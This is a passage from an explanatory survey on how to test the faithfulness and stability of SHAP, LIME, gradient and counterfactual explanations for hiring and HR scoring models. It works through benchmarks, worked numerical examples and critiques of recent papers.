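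A method can also pass for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, modified gradient-times-input so that the map keeps a pixel only if the chosen label gives it a higher positive score, or a lower negative score, than every other label does. In a scrambled network no label has an advantage, so with many labels the map goes nearly blank. Gupta and Arora present this as a fix and argue mathematically that a well-trained network's map keeps much of its content. But the blank map shows only that the method reacts to scrambling, not that the pixels it keeps in a trained network are the ones that mattered.

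A method must therefore pass to explain what a model has learned, but passing is not enough. A method that printed an arbitrary weight from the model next to each feature would pass and explain nothing. SHAP values would change if someone scrambled the scores of model A or model B from the previous section, but they cannot distinguish the two models for the candidate with five years of experience.

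The failures concern particular methods on image networks. They do not show that SHAP on a tabular HR model ignores the model's weights. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the candidate's score and the base value, so if scrambling the weights changes that difference, at least one SHAP value must change. Guided Backpropagation has no such constraint. A bar chart of SHAP values also normally shows whether each value is positive or negative, which a brightness map leaves out. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, not as a final verdict on existing methods.

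### Data with a known rule

Randomisation tests show whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Researchers can test whether the explanation picks the right features only in cases where they already know which features those are.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built such cases for data in tables. Each artificial table has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three possible outcomes. A rule scores each outcome using five or six of the features, and the other 14 or 15 have no effect. Katakam added random noise to the scores and assigned each row the outcome with the highest score. There were three kinds of rule: a weighted sum, one containing curves such as sines and squares, and one consisting mostly of products of two features. A neural network trained to predict the outcomes was right on 92, 85 and 84 per cent of new rows respectively.

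The benchmark's clearest measure is the share of total attribution that a method gives to features with no effect, averaged over four repetitions.

| Method | Weighted sum | Curves | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Equal amounts to all 20 features | 75% | 75% | 70% |

All the methods did much better than an equal split on the weighted sum. On the products, half of SHAP's attribution went to features unrelated to the outcome, and LIME was close to the equal split. LIME was best at naming the most important features for the weighted sum, with 92 per cent correct against 80 per cent for SHAP. Because LIME fits a linear formula, it was expected to do worse on the products, where it got 37 per cent correct, compared with 30 per cent for picking features at random.

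AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. Like several older methods, it multiplies the gradient by the candidate's difference from the average, but it first filters the gradient to keep only patterns that are strong across the training data. Because it computes little more than one gradient per row, it took at most a tenth of a second per table, while SHAP took 33 seconds.

A weakness in the benchmark affects every figure in the table. Katakam scores explanations against the rule that generated the data, but a faithful explanation has to describe the network. The networks classified every training row correctly, including rows where random noise had altered the outcome, so they must have memorised some of them and may well have used the irrelevant features to do it. If they did, a faithful explanation would include those features and be marked down for it. Katakam excludes misclassified rows from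 the scores for a similar reason, but a network can also rely on an irrelevant feature when it classifies a row correctly.

This weakness could favour AGOP-IxG. A filter that removes whatever is rare in the training data might also remove a real effect that the model applies to only a few people. If a hiring model marked down a few applicants for an unusual job title, the filtered explanation could leave that out, even though HR would want to know about it.

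The reference answers for the weighted sum also count only the winning outcome's score, although all three scores determine which outcome wins. Katakam tested only neural networks, so the ranking of methods may not hold for the tree-based models that many employers' tools could use.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid confusing the rule with the model by planting a flaw and confirming that the model has picked it up. The newsgroup classifier learned to rely on the word "Posting" by accident, but a researcher can create a similar shortcut on purpose. Suppose she adds the line "Ref: A7" to the CV of every successful applicant in the training data and trains a model. She then scores new CVs with and without the line. If a CV scores 80 with the line and 30 without it, the model uses the line, and an explanation for that CV that gives the line no weight is wrong.

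The experiment also needs a second model, trained on CVs without the line. If the explanations for that model still highlight "Ref: A7" when someone inserts it, even though the score doesn't change, the method raises false alarms. A method that succeeds with both models may still fail on a real hiring model, because the planted line has one large effect, while a real model may disadvantage people through the combined weak effects of postcode, career gaps and part-time work.

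### Removing features to measure faithfulness

Most employers will have neither a scrambled copy of their model nor one with a planted flaw. Perturbation measures only require rerunning the existing model on altered records. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight of these measures, and four types are enough to show the differences.

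| Measure | Calculation | A faithful explanation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove features from the highest attribution downwards and average the falls in the score | High |
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in the score after removing the highlighted features | High |
| Sufficiency | Fall in the score after removing everything except the highlighted features | Low |
| Infidelity | Average squared error when the attributions serve as predictions of changes in the score | Low |

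In symbols, the infidelity of the attributions *φ* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where *s(x)* is the score of record *x* and *I* is a randomly drawn change to the record. The first term is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and the square bracket is the fall that actually occurs.

Infidelity does not measure how good the model is. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that infidelity stayed low, or even fell, as they randomised BERT.

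A more serious problem is that removing features produces records unlike any in the model's training data. If a developer sets an applicant's years in her current job to zero but leaves her start date as 2015, the record contradicts itself. Deleting words from a CV leaves broken sentences. If the score then falls, the feature may have mattered, or the model may behave erratically on unusual input.

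Results from Zimmermann and Loho suggest how large this effect can be. They replaced pixels with the picture's average colour, either in order of attribution or in random order, and measured how fast the network's score for the right object fell. The table gives their results for a network called ResNet18, where a higher number means a faster fall.

| Order of deletion | Fall while deleting the first 5% of pixels | Pictures in which the top pixel lies on the object |
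|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.076 | 95% |
| Random | 0.147 | 44% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.212 | 87% |

By this measure, GradCAM is less faithful than chance, although it nearly always points at the object and passed the randomisation test on other networks. Guided Backpropagation, which failed that test, scores best of the three. One likely reason for GradCAM's low score is that random deletion scatters specks across the picture, which could disrupt a network's output more than removing one compact patch. If so, the deletion score partly measures how disruptive the pattern of deleted pixels is.

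Each way of keeping the altered records realistic has a drawback. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a missing feature with a reference value from averaging the score over cases that share the remaining features. The average stays close to real records but is hard to estimate when there are many features. The two approaches give the same result only if the features are statistically independent, and features in a CV rarely are.

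Another option is to retrain the model after each removal, so that it is fitted to the altered records. Katakam did this with census records used to predict income and with credit card data. The five explanation methods performed almost identically, and AGOP-IxG came last on the census records. With four of the methods, accuracy on those records rose slightly, from 81.5 to about 82 per cent, after the most important 5 to 10 per cent of features were removed. Katakam's explanation is that correlated features carried the same information. Retraining therefore shows how much information the features contain, but the retrained model is not the one whose decision needed explaining.

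### One candidate, three best explanations

The measures can disagree even when every calculation is exact. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model of four yes/no features, which translates easily into hiring. A candidate with a degree, experience, languages and a certificate scores 20. Removing only the degree lowers the score by 12 points, only experience by 3, only languages by 2, and only the certificate by 1. A candidate with just two of the features scores 1 for the degree and experience, 7 for experience and languages, 6 for languages and the certificate, and 5 for the degree and the certificate.

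Consider three explanations of this candidate's score, each of which highlights the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions (degree, experience, languages, certificate) | Highlighted features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Degree, experience | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Experience, languages | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
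| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Languages, certificate | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first, and infidelity and comprehensiveness put all three in opposite order. The top explanation has zero infidelity because its numbers match the effect of removing each feature on its own. But it does worst on sufficiency, because a candidate with only the two features it highlights would score 1 point. The bottom explanation does best on comprehensiveness, because removing languages and the certificate together lowers the score by 19 points, more than removing the degree and experience together. Gaining a feature never lowers anyone's score, so the model is not perverse.

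Shanklin and colleagues argue that further research will not find a single correct measure, because an explanation such as "degree and experience" can mean several things. A recruiter could take it to mean that each feature matters by itself, that the two together are enough to produce the score, or that the candidate would score badly without both. Each reading needs a different test, and the choice of test depends on what the explanation is for.

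Listing the largest attributions as "main reasons" is already a choice of this kind. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining rejections to borrowers. It names the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley contributions. They show that this favours the factors for which substituting an approved applicant's value is most closely associated with improvements in the score, averaged over many combinations of factors. An applicant who reads those reasons as a list of what would be enough to get her approved is applying a different standard from the one used to select them.

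## How attributions change with the method, its settings and the model

An employer who explains the same candidate's score twice can get two different lists of reasons. One of them may be wrong, because software often only estimates the attributions. But both can also be correct if the software compared the candidate with different people each time, or if the vendor retrained the model in between. A recruiter who sees only the lists cannot tell which happened.

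### The choice of baseline

Suppose a model gives 10 points for each year of experience, and a candidate has five years. Her experience gets a SHAP value of +20 if the baseline is all applicants, who average three years, but −20 if the baseline is last year's interviewees, who averaged seven. Both values are correct, because her experience earns her 20 points more than the average applicant's and 20 fewer than the average interviewee's. A recruiter who sees −20 without knowing the baseline might conclude that the model penalises experience.

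Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including a record of zeros, the average record and a sample of real records. A record of zeros makes little sense in HR, where it could describe an applicant aged zero. The average record can also describe someone who doesn't exist. Suppose a model gives 40 points to anyone with more than three years of experience, and half the applicants have none while the other half have eight years. The average record then has four years and scores 40. A candidate with eight years also scores 40, so her experience gets an attribution of zero against the average record. Against the real applicants, whose scores average 20, it gets +20.

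Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting choices such as the baseline. On a hiring dashboard, one line could be enough, such as "compared with all applicants for this job".

### How developers code the record

Developers also decide how to represent the data as features, and this choice can change the attributions. They can store age as a number or as a range, and department as one column or as ten yes/no columns. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 30-year-old woman whom a lender rejects. Most people in the lender's data are older, so her age stands out and gets a large attribution. If the explanation uses only the range "under 50", she is in the same range as most of the others and the attribution shrinks.

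They found the same effect in US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, grouping ages into ranges cut the SHAP value of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first to fifth in the ranking. The model was the same, and both sets of attributions added up to the same decision, so checking the total would not have revealed the difference.

In a larger set of tests, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each coding. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking, and often fell three to five places where it had been the most important feature. These figures are harder to interpret, because a model that receives only age ranges has less information about age to use, so a lower attribution may describe that model faithfully.

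Splitting one trait into several yes/no columns can also hide its influence. Suppose three columns for contract type get attributions of +4, +3 and +3, and experience gets +6. A dashboard that shows only the top reason will show experience, although contract type contributed 10 points in total. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns for race before they judge its importance, and an HR manager should ask for the same with any trait that the software has split. A vendor can make attributions look harmless, so its own charts are weak evidence that its model is fair.

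### Two features that always go together

A harder question is how to divide credit between two correlated features that carry the same information. Suppose an employer scores its staff for a leadership programme using two yes/no features, whether someone is in the upper pay grade and whether they are in the upper salary band. Half the staff are in both and half are in neither. The employer has three models available.

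| Record | Grade model (10 × grade) | Band model (10 × band) | Mixed model (5 × grade + 5 × band) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (half the staff) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither (half the staff) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade only (nobody) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Band only (nobody) | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The models give every real employee the same score, so no test on actual staff records could tell them apart.

To compute SHAP values, the software needs a score for an employee whose grade it knows and whose band it doesn't. Interventional SHAP keeps her grade and fills in the band from employees drawn at random from the whole staff. Conditional SHAP draws only from employees who share her grade. In symbols,

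$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

where *x<sub>S</sub>* is the employee's own values for the features in *S*, *X* is a randomly drawn employee, and *S̄* is the set of remaining features.

An employee with both features scores 10 under the band model, against a staff average of 5. When only her grade is fixed, interventional SHAP places her in the upper band in half the draws, so the average score stays at 5 and the grade gets zero. Under conditional SHAP, everyone who shares her grade is also in the upper band, so the average is already 10. The grade therefore adds 5 when it enters first and nothing when it enters second, which averages 2.5, even though the band model does not use the grade.

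| Attributions (grade, band) | Grade model | Band model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

All six results are correct, but an HR manager can misread both the interventional and the conditional SHAP values. Interventional values show which inputs the formula uses, while conditional values show how learning a feature changes the score someone would expect.

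Under the grade model, everyone in the upper salary band scores 10 and everyone else scores 0, but interventional SHAP gives the band zero. The manager may wrongly infer that salary band has nothing to do with who gets a high score. She may make the same mistake about grade under the band model, where grade gets zero. Under the mixed model, moving this employee out of the upper band would lower the score by 5 points, but she may infer that it would fall by only 2.5.

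Conditional SHAP's attributions of 2.5 to each feature suggest that the model uses both. A manager might then tell an employee who has neither that moving to the upper band would help. The move would gain him 10 points under the band model, 5 under the mixed model and none under the grade model. The manager also couldn't tell from these attributions whether the vendor had swapped one model for another.

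These mistakes matter more when a feature stands in for a protected trait. Suppose all the men are in the upper band and all the women are in the lower one. Both the band and the grade then stand in for sex. If the vendor uses the grade model, interventional SHAP gives the band zero, and a manager who knows that the band tracks sex might conclude that the model doesn't discriminate. Conditional SHAP gives the band 2.5, and she might ask the vendor to remove it, which would not change any scores. Under all three models, men score 10 and women score 0. She would find that gap by comparing the average scores of men and women, without any attribution.

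The choice of model matters once the pattern breaks. If a new pay scheme puts recently promoted staff in the upper grade but leaves them in the lower band, they will score 10, 0 or 5, depending on the model. Interventional SHAP would have given some warning of this difference, and a counterfactual test that changes only the band would have shown it directly.

### Disagreement between methods

SHAP, LIME and gradients can also give different attributions for the same model and the same person. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a gradient describes the effect of a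 tiny change to the record, while SHAP describes a difference from a baseline.

Katakam's 2026 benchmark gives newer but less direct evidence. It compares each method's ranking with the rule that generated the artificial data.

| Average rank correlation with the rule | Weighted sum | Curves | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
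| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

LIME and SHAP score similarly when the rule is a weighted sum. When the rule consists mostly of products, their scores differ so much that they must often have ranked the features differently. But similar scores don't prove that two methods agree, because each could be wrong about different features.

Katakam's retraining test on real data gave nearly identical results for all the methods, but it used each method's attributions averaged over many people, which can hide large differences between methods for any one person. Two methods may therefore agree on what drives resignation scores across a company but give different reasons for one employee's score.

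Katakam considers it circular to trust attributions because several methods agree on them, since this favors methods that resemble each other. Measures of faithfulness can't always be used to decide which attributions to trust, because different measures conflict.

### Sampling noise

Two runs of SHAP can give different attributions even when the model, the baseline and the version of SHAP stay the same. The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Fast exact methods exist for tree-based models, but for other models the software usually scores a random sample of subsets and estimates the rest.

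*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that attributions can change when the same estimator is run again. In one example, a model predicts with high confidence that an applicant is a bad credit risk. A second run on the same model and applicant replaces the main reasons with savings, checking account status and credit history. The paper finds such changes across several datasets and types of model, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a reliable explanation.

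This difference is an error, unlike those described so far, because an exact answer exists. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to that answer. Fixing the software's random seed makes every run produce the same chart but doesn't make the chart more accurate.

*The Attribution Impossibility* compares the size of this error with the effect of retraining. It uses medical data with 30 measurements, which form 435 pairs, and counts a pair as unstable if its order reverses in more than 10 per cent of comparisons.

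| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| SHAP's random sample of 200 baseline cases | 4% |
| SHAP's random sample of 50 baseline cases | 11% |
| The neural network, trained 20 times from different random starting points | 87% |

These rankings are averages over many cases, so one person's explanation could be noisier. Still, a bigger sample would remove only a small part of the instability an employer sees when a vendor updates its model.

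### Retraining the model

Training usually involves some randomness, such as which rows of data the software uses at each step. Two runs can therefore produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. These models may also make different decisions about the same applicant, which can give her grounds to challenge the result.

*The Attribution Impossibility* includes a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 tree-based models trained on each. The 20 models differed only in their random seed. In 68 per cent of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was unstable, meaning that three or more of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order of importance from the rest. Among datasets with 20 or more features, the share was 93 per cent. One unstable pair is enough to count a dataset, so these figures do not mean that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

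A simulation in the same paper is closer to how a rejection letter gives reasons. It used 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43 per cent got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. This result depends heavily on how the authors built the data. In another of their simulations, the features were correlated about as strongly, but there were no changes.

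They also found no unstable pairs of features in 32,581 real loan records. Age and length of credit history were strongly correlated (0.86), but age contributed about three times as much, so it ranked higher in every model. Correlation makes a ranking unstable only when the features are also about equally important.

### The argument that no ranking can have every virtue

From this instability, the paper derives a general impossibility result about rankings of features. The argument has four premises, which the grade and band example can illustrate:

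- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts grade above band whenever the model gives grade the larger attribution, and the same for any other pair.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it always places one of two features above the other. This has nothing to do with the adding-up condition that shares the name.
- For any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first feature the larger attribution and another that gives it to the second.

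Suppose a complete ranking puts grade above band. If the ranking is stable, it must keep that order for the band model. But interventional SHAP assigns 5 to band and 0 to grade in the band model, so a faithful ranking must put band first. A ranking that puts band above grade leads to the same contradiction for the grade model. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The proof is valid, but the paper uses the word "faithful" inconsistently. It proposes reporting grade and band as tied. By the paper's own definition, a tie is unfaithful to the grade model, which assigns 5 to grade and 0 to band. A tie is faithful only in the weaker sense that it never ranks the wrong feature first.

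The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. Its derivation covers features that are interchangeable in the data, provided the training involves chance and treats them alike. Few real features are fully interchangeable, although some come close. In the medical data, two measurements of cell nucleus size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons. Another pair, correlated at 0.82 but different in importance, did so in only 2 per cent. With random sampling turned off in the training software, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

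They also claim that conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem when two features have equal causal effects. Grade and band are a counterexample, because conditional SHAP gives them equal attributions under all three models, so the fourth premise fails. But equal attributions also prevent anyone from telling which feature the model uses. The paper's experiments don't settle the question. They were run with the interventional setting of a SHAP package, which the paper acknowledges is not a definitive test of conditional SHAP.

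*The Attribution Impossibility* is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers, and its title page names no journal or conference. They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof but cannot establish that the premises hold for real data. The paper also contains mistakes that a reviewer might have caught. It reports that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness (in the adding-up sense) and linearity are incompatible, although SHAP has both properties. Two of its tables also give different reversal rates, 48 per cent and zero, for what appears to be the same simulated setting.

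Whether the conclusion matters to an employer depends on what the employer wants to know. If the grade model rejected someone, "because of your grade" is a true explanation, even if another training run would have produced the band model. Stability matters more to an HR manager who uses attributions to learn why employees generally resign, because a finding that changes with the random seed is weak evidence about the workforce.

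The same distinction applies to the paper's claim that a SHAP audit for discrimination can be a coin flip, because chance in training decides whether a proxy for a protected trait ranks above a harmless feature when the two are correlated and about equally important. An auditor who applies an exact method to one finished model will get the same ranking every time. The ranking may describe that model correctly and still, as with grade and band, give the auditor no information about the gap between men and women.

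### What averaging over models gives up

The paper's remedy is to train many models and average their attributions. On artificial data, averaging 25 models cut reversals among correlated features from between 16 and 19 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent. To keep reversals between two features below 5 per cent, the paper estimates that the number of models *M* must satisfy

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

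where *Δ* is the average gap between the two attributions and *σ* measures how much that gap varies from one model to the next. For the two measurements of nucleus size, this comes to about 120 models. The authors report no reversals with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there may have been no second group to compare with the first.

Averaging attributions across models loses the order of features within a correlated group, and the result no longer describes the model that made the decision. Averaging the interventional attributions for the grade and band models gives each feature 2.5 points. If the employer uses the grade model, the average credits the band with points that the model never awarded for it. The paper accepts this limitation and, for questions about one deployed model, recommends showing that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

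They also suggest reporting the total attribution for a group of correlated features. Treating grade and band as one feature, "pay level", gives that feature 5 points under all three models with either version of SHAP. An HR manager can rely on that number after retraining, but would still need a counterfactual test to find out whether the current model uses the grade, the band or both.

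## Computational studies of counterfactual explanations

Anyone who can run the model can confirm a counterfactual explanation by entering the altered record. Most difficulties arise when an applicant treats the explanation as advice.

### How software finds a counterfactual

Suppose an employer scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score}=4\times\text{years of experience}+10\times\text{certificate}+0.5\times\text{test mark}$$

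where "certificate" is 1 for applicants who have one and 0 for everyone else. The cut-off for an interview is 70. A candidate with five years of experience, no certificate and a test mark of 80 out of 100 scores 60, so she needs 10 more points. A certificate would be enough, and so would 2.5 more years of experience or 20 more marks.

With a formula this short, a person can work that out by hand. With a larger model, software has to search for an answer. Wachter and colleagues define the search as

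$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where *x* is the candidate's record, *x'* is an altered record and *y'* is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the distance *d* penalises changing the record. The software finds the best *x'* for one value of *λ*, raises *λ* to give the target more weight, and repeats this until the score is close enough. If only experience can change in the example, and the distance counts each two years as 1, the search stops at a score of 63.75 when *λ* is 0.01 and at 69.94 when *λ* is 1. Both are below 70, so a developer should aim slightly above the cut-off and rerun the model on the result.

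To compare years with marks, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between an applicant's value and the median. If the deviation is 2 years for experience and 10 marks for the test, 2.5 more years count as 1.25 and 20 more marks count as 2, so the software recommends more experience, the smaller change. This doesn't work for the certificate, because the median absolute deviation of a yes/no feature is zero unless exactly half the applicants have it. The developer has to choose how much the certificate counts, and any value below 1.25 makes it the recommended change.

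Adding up the changes in this way also favours explanations that alter few features. One more year and 12 more marks would reach the cut-off, but these changes add up to 1.7, which is more than the total for changing experience alone. If the software left out the certificate and squared the changes before adding them up, it would recommend about 1.8 more years and 5.6 more marks.

Developers can add constraints to keep the advice realistic. *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (De Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes records that could not exist, such as someone who is both married and single, from records that a particular person could not reach, such as one that makes an older applicant 20 again. Some methods let developers penalize or forbid certain changes. Another method, FACE, looks for paths through regions where real records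 are common.

### A test on employment data

De Oliveira and colleagues applied a counterfactual search to data from VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders. The data had 5,000 yes/no features covering competencies, qualifications and languages, and the average record listed 11. A model predicted each record's "job reach", the number of jobs its skills would match fully or partly. The researchers counted a reach above the 90th percentile as a favourable result.

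They compared the counterfactual search with changing the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 1,000 CVs with an unfavourable result. The table shows the share of CVs whose result became favourable.

| Features changed | Counterfactual search | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 40.2% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 25.0% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 27.2% | 6.7% |

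The search needed 3.33 changes on average and took 56 seconds per CV. It had an advantage over LIME and SHAP because it looks for changes that alter the result, while they explain the score. But the comparison shows that if a careers adviser used the top SHAP features as a to-do list, the model would still give nearly three-quarters of these people an unfavourable result after five changes.

The researchers also tested what a training agency should teach people with IT qualifications. Adding the five skills that IT employers most often request gave 5.9 per cent of them a favourable result, while adding the five that appeared most often in counterfactuals did so for 78.4 per cent.

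Nobody in the study learned a skill or got a job, so these figures only show how to change the model's output. The paper is also unclear about whether its data represent jobs or people. It describes the data as the skills that positions require, but calls the sample it tested CVs.

### One true reason among several

"You would have got an interview with a certificate" is true of the candidate who scored 60, but it mentions only one of three changes that would each have been sufficient. A recruiter might conclude that the job requires a certificate, although an applicant with eight years of experience and a mark of 80 passes without one. None of the three changes is necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves more generally that sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous, especially when features can take many values, and that necessary reasons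 may not exist.

Giving only some of the reasons for a decision can hide discrimination. Suppose the candidate's 60 points include a 10-point deduction for a career gap. She would have passed without the deduction, but software that recommends only changes she can still make will leave it out. Wachter and colleagues found a related pattern in a model that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. They point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but that race may still matter when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

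*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that focusing on the easiest changes could make people believe they controlled an outcome that depended largely on a characteristic such as race. An HR manager checking for discrimination should therefore let the search for counterfactuals change every feature, even though an applicant who wants advice needs a narrower search.

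One remedy is to give several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest and as software such as DiCE does. The candidate could then choose between studying, waiting and retaking the test. Barocas and colleagues object that a large enough set would reveal the model, which many companies want to keep secret. Even here, anyone who learns that 2.5 more years or 20 more marks would be just enough can work out that a year is worth eight marks.

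### From a changed record to a real action

A counterfactual holds everything else in the record fixed, which people often can't do. If the candidate waits 2.5 years and the employer then makes her retake the test, a mark of 75 would leave her with 67.5 points. She would have followed the advice, but nobody told her that it depended on her old mark staying the same.

Barocas and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of a credit model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that he needs a higher income could wait for a raise or change jobs. If he waits, his length of employment also increases, so he may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. If he changes jobs, his length of employment resets, so he may still be rejected at the stated income.

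They also argue that a distance based on the training data is a poor measure of the effort a change takes. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. A certificate that takes evening classes is a bigger commitment for a single parent than for someone whose employer gives her time off to study. Asking applicants about their circumstances would help tailor the software's advice, but it would also give the company more private information about them.

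The software also lacks information about the person's other priorities. Someone planning to move to a job with better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current job because a lender values long employment.

Exceeding the recommended value can also backfire. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more.

### Records unlike any real applicant's

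A complicated model may accept a record only because of a quirk in an area where it had no training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the model's decision changing along the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region of favourable decisions that contains no such example.

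The researchers generated many artificial records around each test case to look for pockets of unjustified counterfactuals. Across four datasets and two types of model, between 29 and 81 per cent of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The highest figure came from data on reoffending, where on average about 27 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Depending on the method and dataset, 63 to 100 per cent of the counterfactuals produced were justified, with a range of 94 to 98 per cent on the reoffending data. Pockets of unjustified counterfactuals are common, but the methods' results usually fell outside them, even in these difficult cases. Methods that allowed somewhat larger changes tended to do better,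 so the nearest counterfactual isn't always the most trustworthy.

Simple models can avoid this problem. Logistic regression, which applies a cut-off to a weighted sum much like the certificate formula, has no unjustified counterfactuals. But a justified counterfactual can still be impossible. Under the certificate formula, a counterfactual with a test mark of 300 would count as justified, because a series of increasingly ordinary records connects it to real successful applicants. Developers therefore need to set separate limits on the values the search may use.

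### Small changes to the input

Many search programs adjust the record in small steps and stop when no further step improves the result. They may therefore miss a much easier change, and a slightly different starting point can produce a different answer.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a dishonest developer could design a model whose counterfactual explanations hide unequal treatment. They trained neural networks on credit and crime data so that the advised changes looked about equally demanding for two groups. When they slightly altered the records of one group, the same search found much easier changes for its members. In one example, they altered a man's age by half a year. An auditor who compared only the advice for the original records would have missed the unequal treatment.

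Slack and colleagues built these models to misbehave, so their results show that manipulation is possible but not how often it happens. In their simplest illustration, a model trained in the ordinary way led to the same counterfactual from both starting points. They found that adding random noise to the starting point, searching over fewer features and using a smaller model all made manipulation harder. In one test, however, using a much smaller network also reduced accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent.

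### When the employer retrains the model

Suppose the candidate gets her certificate, but the employer has retrained the model in the meantime and a certificate is now worth only 8 points. She scores 68 and is rejected again, even though the original explanation was true of the old model.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, review earlier evidence of this problem. Rawal and colleagues (2020) found that advice can fail when a model is updated with data from a later period or another place. Pawelczyk and colleagues, among others, found that it can also fail when the model is retrained on the same data.

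One response is robust recourse, which looks for changes that would still work if the model shifted somewhat. In the example, the software could recommend a certificate and four more marks, which would give 72 points under the old model and exactly 70 under the new one. The extra marks are wasted effort if the model stays the same, and they are not enough if it changes more than the developer expected.

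Another response is to treat a counterfactual as a commitment, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the better decision even if the model has changed. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to do this. Such a commitment would be harder to keep in hiring than in lending. If an employer interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants for each vacancy, the cut-off depends on who else applies, and it can rise even if the model stays the same.

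### Changing the score and changing the person

The advice can also change the model. Suppose the certificate comes from a weekend course that teaches very little, but good applicants have tended to take it. If hundreds of rejected applicants take the course because of the advice, the certificate will no longer separate strong candidates from weak ones, and retraining will reduce its weight. König and colleagues call this performativity.

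Their example is a company that hires software engineers. A master's degree teaches people to program, so it is a cause of being qualified. Activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is mostly an effect of being qualified, and free tools can fake it by posting automatic updates every day. Both may raise an applicant's score, but only the degree makes her a better engineer.

König and colleagues compare three ways of choosing advice.

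| Method | Looks for the cheapest change that | Could recommend more GitHub activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | produces a record the model accepts | Yes |
| Causal recourse | makes acceptance likely, allowing for effects on other features | Yes |
| Improvement-focused recourse | makes the person likely to be qualified | No |

Causal recourse, which Karimi and colleagues developed, accounts for the effects one change has on other features, such as when a new job resets an applicant's length of employment. It does not check whether the change makes him a better borrower, so it can still recommend something that only improves his score.

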